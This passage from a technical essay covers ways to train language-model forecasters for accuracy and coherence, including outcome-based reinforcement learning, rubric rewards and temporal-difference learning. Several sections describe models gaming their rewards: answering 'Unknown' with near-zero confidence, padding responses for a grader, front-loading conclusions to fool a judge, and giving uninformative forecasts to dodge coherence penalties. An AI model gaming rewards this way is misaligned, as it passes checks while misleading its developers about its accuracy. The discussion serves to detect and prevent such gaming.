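Yuan and colleagues trained a second model to repair the forecasts. For each question, they generated a cluster of related questions that included its opposite, a set of alternative outcomes where possible, and a chain of nested events, such as winning by at least 1% and by at least 5%. Clusters averaged about seven questions. The GPT-5.1 system searched the news and answered each question separately, with a probability and reasons. The second model, the open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read the whole cluster, including the reasons, and produced a new probability for each question.

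The reasons matter because logic alone can't show which answer to change. In Yuan and colleagues' example, a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent answers are 45% for both. Changing both to 45% improves both forecasts if the right answers are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it was already right. A model that uses the reasons might detect that the 50% rests on an old poll and lower only that forecast.

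Training adjusted the second model to minimise a loss, a single number that combines three goals:

loss = 0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × average squared change from the first forecasts + 0.33 × contradiction penalty.

For an event and its opposite, or a full set of alternative outcomes, the penalty is the square of the difference between the probabilities' sum and 100%. For nested events, the penalty is five times the amount by which the narrower event's probability exceeds the broader one's. The middle term keeps the model's forecasts close to the first ones.

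The researchers trained a forecaster on ForecastBench questions released up to February 2026 and tested it on 1,587 questions from May to July. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, to 0.138. Violations fell by 89% for negation, 90% for alternative outcomes and 83% for nested events. Mechanically adjusting forecasts to the nearest coherent set (a projection) improved accuracy by only 2.8%, and prompting GPT-5.1 without the reasons reduced it by 4.0%.

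Projection has a guarantee like the trader's. Moving a cluster's forecasts to the nearest coherent set can't worsen their total Brier score, because the outcomes are coherent. But Yuan and colleagues' main score counts only the original question in each cluster, and much of the improvement can be on the other questions.

They also retrained the model with one ingredient missing at a time, and tried GPT-5.1 in its place.

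| Version | Change in Brier score | Change in negation and partition violations | Change in nesting violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No contradiction penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No reasons from the first forecaster | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1 instead of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |

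Removing either the contradiction penalty or the related questions left the accuracy gain intact. Removing the reasons eliminated most of the gain, even though the forecasts were still nearly as coherent. The penalty therefore helped make the answers agree, but the accuracy gain seems to have come from learning to weigh the reasons against known outcomes.

The Brier term in the training loss uses outcomes for every original question, and none of the researchers' comparisons removes it. The researchers also used outcomes to choose which saved version of the model to test. The other two loss terms reward balancing coherence against closeness to the first forecasts, so a model trained on those alone would mostly learn to imitate the mechanical projection.

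The related questions had no recorded outcomes, so they affected training only through the other two terms. A developer could add questions about 2036 in the same way, while questions that resolve within months supply the Brier term. This would probably make the long-range answers more coherent, but the model would still learn only from short-range questions which reasons to rely on.

### Training on outcomes alone

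Some developers leave the tests out of training and check afterwards whether coherence has improved. Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train OpenForecaster, a small model based on Qwen3-8B. In this method, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. They used about 52,000 questions written from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Most of the news questions asked for a name or place, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gave an answer and a probability q that the answer was right. Its reward was 2 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one.

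Even a reward based on outcomes can encourage empty answers. Originally, a right answer earned 1 − (1 − q)², with no separate bonus for being correct. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of the questions, because a wrong answer given with a probability near zero loses almost no reward. Adding a point for each correct answer cut these responses to about 4%.

On the 2028 benchmark, this training reduced OpenForecaster's contradictions by 15% overall but made them worse on negation. The reward didn't compare the answers to two questions, and over 95% of the training questions weren't yes-or-no questions, so the model had little training on an event and its opposite.

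In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) also trained a model, Qwen3-32B, on outcomes alone, using 5,120 yes-or-no questions with horizons from days to several weeks. The model had one chance to forecast each event and got no reward until the event resolved. On 293 Metaculus questions, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A version of Qwen3 seven times larger scored 0.211 without this training.

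*AlphaBet* (2026) extends this approach to whole revision paths, using a single outcome to train several forecasts of the same question made on different dates. This is valid because a rational forecast at any date is the expected outcome given the information available then. The method gives the model practice at revising, but ten forecasts of one event depend on the same outcome, so they are much weaker evidence than forecasts of ten separate events. The trainer still has to wait for each question to resolve.

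### Rewarding good reasoning

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* trains its system, DeepForecaster, with a reward that doesn't use outcomes. DeepForecaster divides its research on a question into segments. At the end of each segment, it writes down its probabilities, the evidence for them and the questions still open, then discards the raw search results. Another language model, GLM-5.2, grades the segment on 15 criteria, covering the searches, the use of evidence, the reasoning, the probabilities and the notes. Each criterion is worth up to 2 points, and the reward is the average grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A segment with a serious fault, such as an invented fact, gets −1 instead.

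The researchers first trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 4,730 example segments, chosen without regard to whether the final forecast was right. They then trained it with the rubric reward on 680 questions, using two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table shows Brier scores on 229 ForecastBench questions and 126 Polymarket questions.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
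|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| After training on examples | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Market price | – | 0.134 |

This is the best evidence so far that a reward that doesn't use outcomes can improve accuracy, but the gain depended heavily on how the model was trained. On Polymarket, most of GRPO's improvement over the untrained model came from the examples rather than the rubric. When the researchers used PPO without the segments or the example training, and graded each attempt as a whole, the ForecastBench score was 0.197, hardly better than before training.

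The questions were also very short-range, with the ForecastBench questions resolving within about three weeks and the Polymarket questions due to resolve the next day. The rubric lets the model use market prices as evidence, but many questions about 2036 have no market price. In one case, a model raised its forecast from 4% to 94% partly because it had found a high price on Polymarket.

A revision test checks only whether many revisions average out as they should, whereas grading reasoning requires judging how large a change each piece of evidence justifies. One of the grader's criteria is whether a change in probability is proportionate to the new evidence, and a model can get full marks for leaving its forecast unchanged if it gives a good reason. Always answering 50% would therefore not be an easy way to earn the reward, as long as the grader could tell that the evidence supported a different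 probability.

The grader can spot an unsupported jump in a single segment, while a revision test might need hundreds of examples. It would probably miss a forecaster that makes only 80% of each justified change, because no single revision would look unreasonable. It could also share the forecaster's mistakes. If both use a 5% yearly hazard when 2% is right, the grader will reward careful arguments for the wrong forecast.

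A model may also learn to write whatever the grader scores highly. After rubric training, responses were 14% longer with PPO and 24% longer with GRPO, despite instructions to the grader not to reward length. More reasoning may have helped the forecasts, but between its first and last recorded forecasts on ForecastBench questions, the GRPO model became more confident (from 69.8% to 74.9% on average) without becoming more accurate (its Brier score went from 0.176 to 0.183). Running the movement test on these forecast paths before and after training would show whether the rubric had improved the model's revisions.

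### Learning from later forecasts

Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out in 1988, offers a way to train on long-range questions before they resolve. It uses a later forecast as the target for an earlier one. After each step, the forecaster adjusts what it would say in the earlier situation:

new p(t) = p(t) + α × [p(t+1) − p(t)].

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the forecast moves towards its target. Once the outcome is known, it replaces p(t+1). The expression in square brackets is the revision, so learning stops when the revisions from each kind of situation average zero, as the martingale property requires.

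To see how this carries information back from short horizons to long ones, take a large set of similar events with deadlines one, two or three years away. The true hazard is 2% a year, but the forecaster starts by assuming 5%. It then observes all the questions for one year. With one year left, 2% of the events happen and the rest miss their deadline, so the average target is 2%. With two years left, 2% happen and the other 98% become one-year questions, which the forecaster still puts at 5%. The average target is

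0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.9%.

The table shows what happens if the forecaster moves all the way to the average target and then goes through the same year of data again.

| Years left | Start | After one pass | After two | After three | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

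Each pass extends the correction to forecasts with deadlines one year further away. The three-year forecast becomes correct after one year of observation because the forecaster has learned from different events at different stages. With deadlines up to ten years away, ten passes through one year of data would lower the ten-year forecast from 40.1% to the correct 18.3%.

Later forecasts are also less noisy targets than outcomes. For a question about whether an event with a constant 5% annual hazard will happen within ten years, the outcome has a variance of 0.24 around the correct initial forecast, while the correct forecast a year later has a variance of 0.019 around the same value. A trainer who could rely on the later forecasts would need about a thirteenth as many questions for the same precision.

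But repeated passes don't add information. If the forecaster observed only 200 questions at each stage, chance could easily produce two or six events in the year instead of the expected four. Applying that yearly rate for ten years would give a forecast of 9.6% or 26.3%. The method also assumes that questions with one year left in 2035 will behave like those with one year left now, and it can't learn about a kind of event that never happens during the observation period. A language model rarely sees exactly the same situation twice, so it also has to recognise which current questions resemble the later stages of a long-range one.

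Recent training methods for event forecasting come close to this idea but do not use it. The theoretical analysis of DeepForecaster defines the ideal reward for a segment of research as the change in the expected final reward, which is a temporal difference. The researchers prove that this reward would, on average, push the model in the same direction as the final reward, with less noise. In practice, they use the rubric grade instead. OpenForecaster, DeepForecaster and Turtel and colleagues' model do not train earlier forecasts towards later ones or use the Martingale Score as a reward.

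### Rewards that a model can game

Temporal-difference learning works only if some of the training targets are actual outcomes. If the trainer in the three-year example removes every event that happens and every deadline that passes, the one-year forecast has no target and stays at 5%. The two-year forecast moves to 5%, and on the next pass the three-year forecast does too. Training then stops because the model gives 5% at every horizon and all the revisions are zero. Any other constant forecast would also satisfy the rule.

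Penalising revisions directly is worse, because it discourages updating even when outcomes are in the loss. Temporal-difference learning moves only the earlier forecast and treats the later one as fixed. A penalty on the squared revision also pulls the later forecast back. Suppose the right forecast is 50% at first and 75% after some favourable news. If the loss is the Brier score of the second forecast plus λ times the squared revision, the best second forecast is

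50% + 25% / (1 + λ).

With λ equal to 1, the model learns to forecast 62.5%, and with λ equal to 9, it forecasts 52.5%. As the weight on the penalty grows, the model stops responding to news. The penalty is wrong in principle, because a rational forecaster's squared revisions should on average equal the uncertainty removed, not zero.

A sounder penalty would use a quantity that is zero for a rational forecaster, such as the average revision or the Martingale Score. This requires care too, because training usually adjusts a model after a small batch of questions. The square of an average over n independent revisions has an expected value of

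(true average revision)² + (variance of revisions) / n.

With 16 revisions and a standard deviation of 10 points, the second term is as large as the penalty for a steady drift of 2.5 points. The model could reduce that term by revising less. A trainer could remove this incentive by splitting each batch in half and multiplying the averages of the two halves, because their random parts are independent and cancel out on average.

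Even then, a constant forecast would get no penalty. The Martingale Score also allows another shortcut, because it comes from a judge that reads the model's reasoning. A model could improve its score by stating its conclusion in the first sentence, so that the judge's estimate hardly changes afterwards. Rewarding falls in p(1 − p) would be no better, since a model could earn that reward most quickly by jumping to 0% or 100%.

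A model can also avoid coherence penalties by making uninformative forecasts. For example, it could satisfy all three of Yuan and colleagues' constraints by giving 25% to each of four alternative outcomes, 75% to the original event's opposite, and 25% to every event in the nested chain. Yuan and colleagues prevent this with a Brier term and a penalty for moving away from the first forecasts.

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to exploit the measure. They suggest choosing checks at random for each question, or training a second model to write the questions on which the forecaster is most likely to contradict itself. A developer should also keep some kinds of check out of training, since ArbitrageForecaster improved on the checks it targeted but got worse on others. Paleka and colleagues found the link between consistency and accuracy in models that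 had not been trained on their checks, and it may not hold for models that have. A developer can test for this with a separate set of short-range questions whose outcomes are known. If contradictions fall during training while the Brier score on those questions gets worse, the model is probably learning to pass the checks while becoming less accurate.
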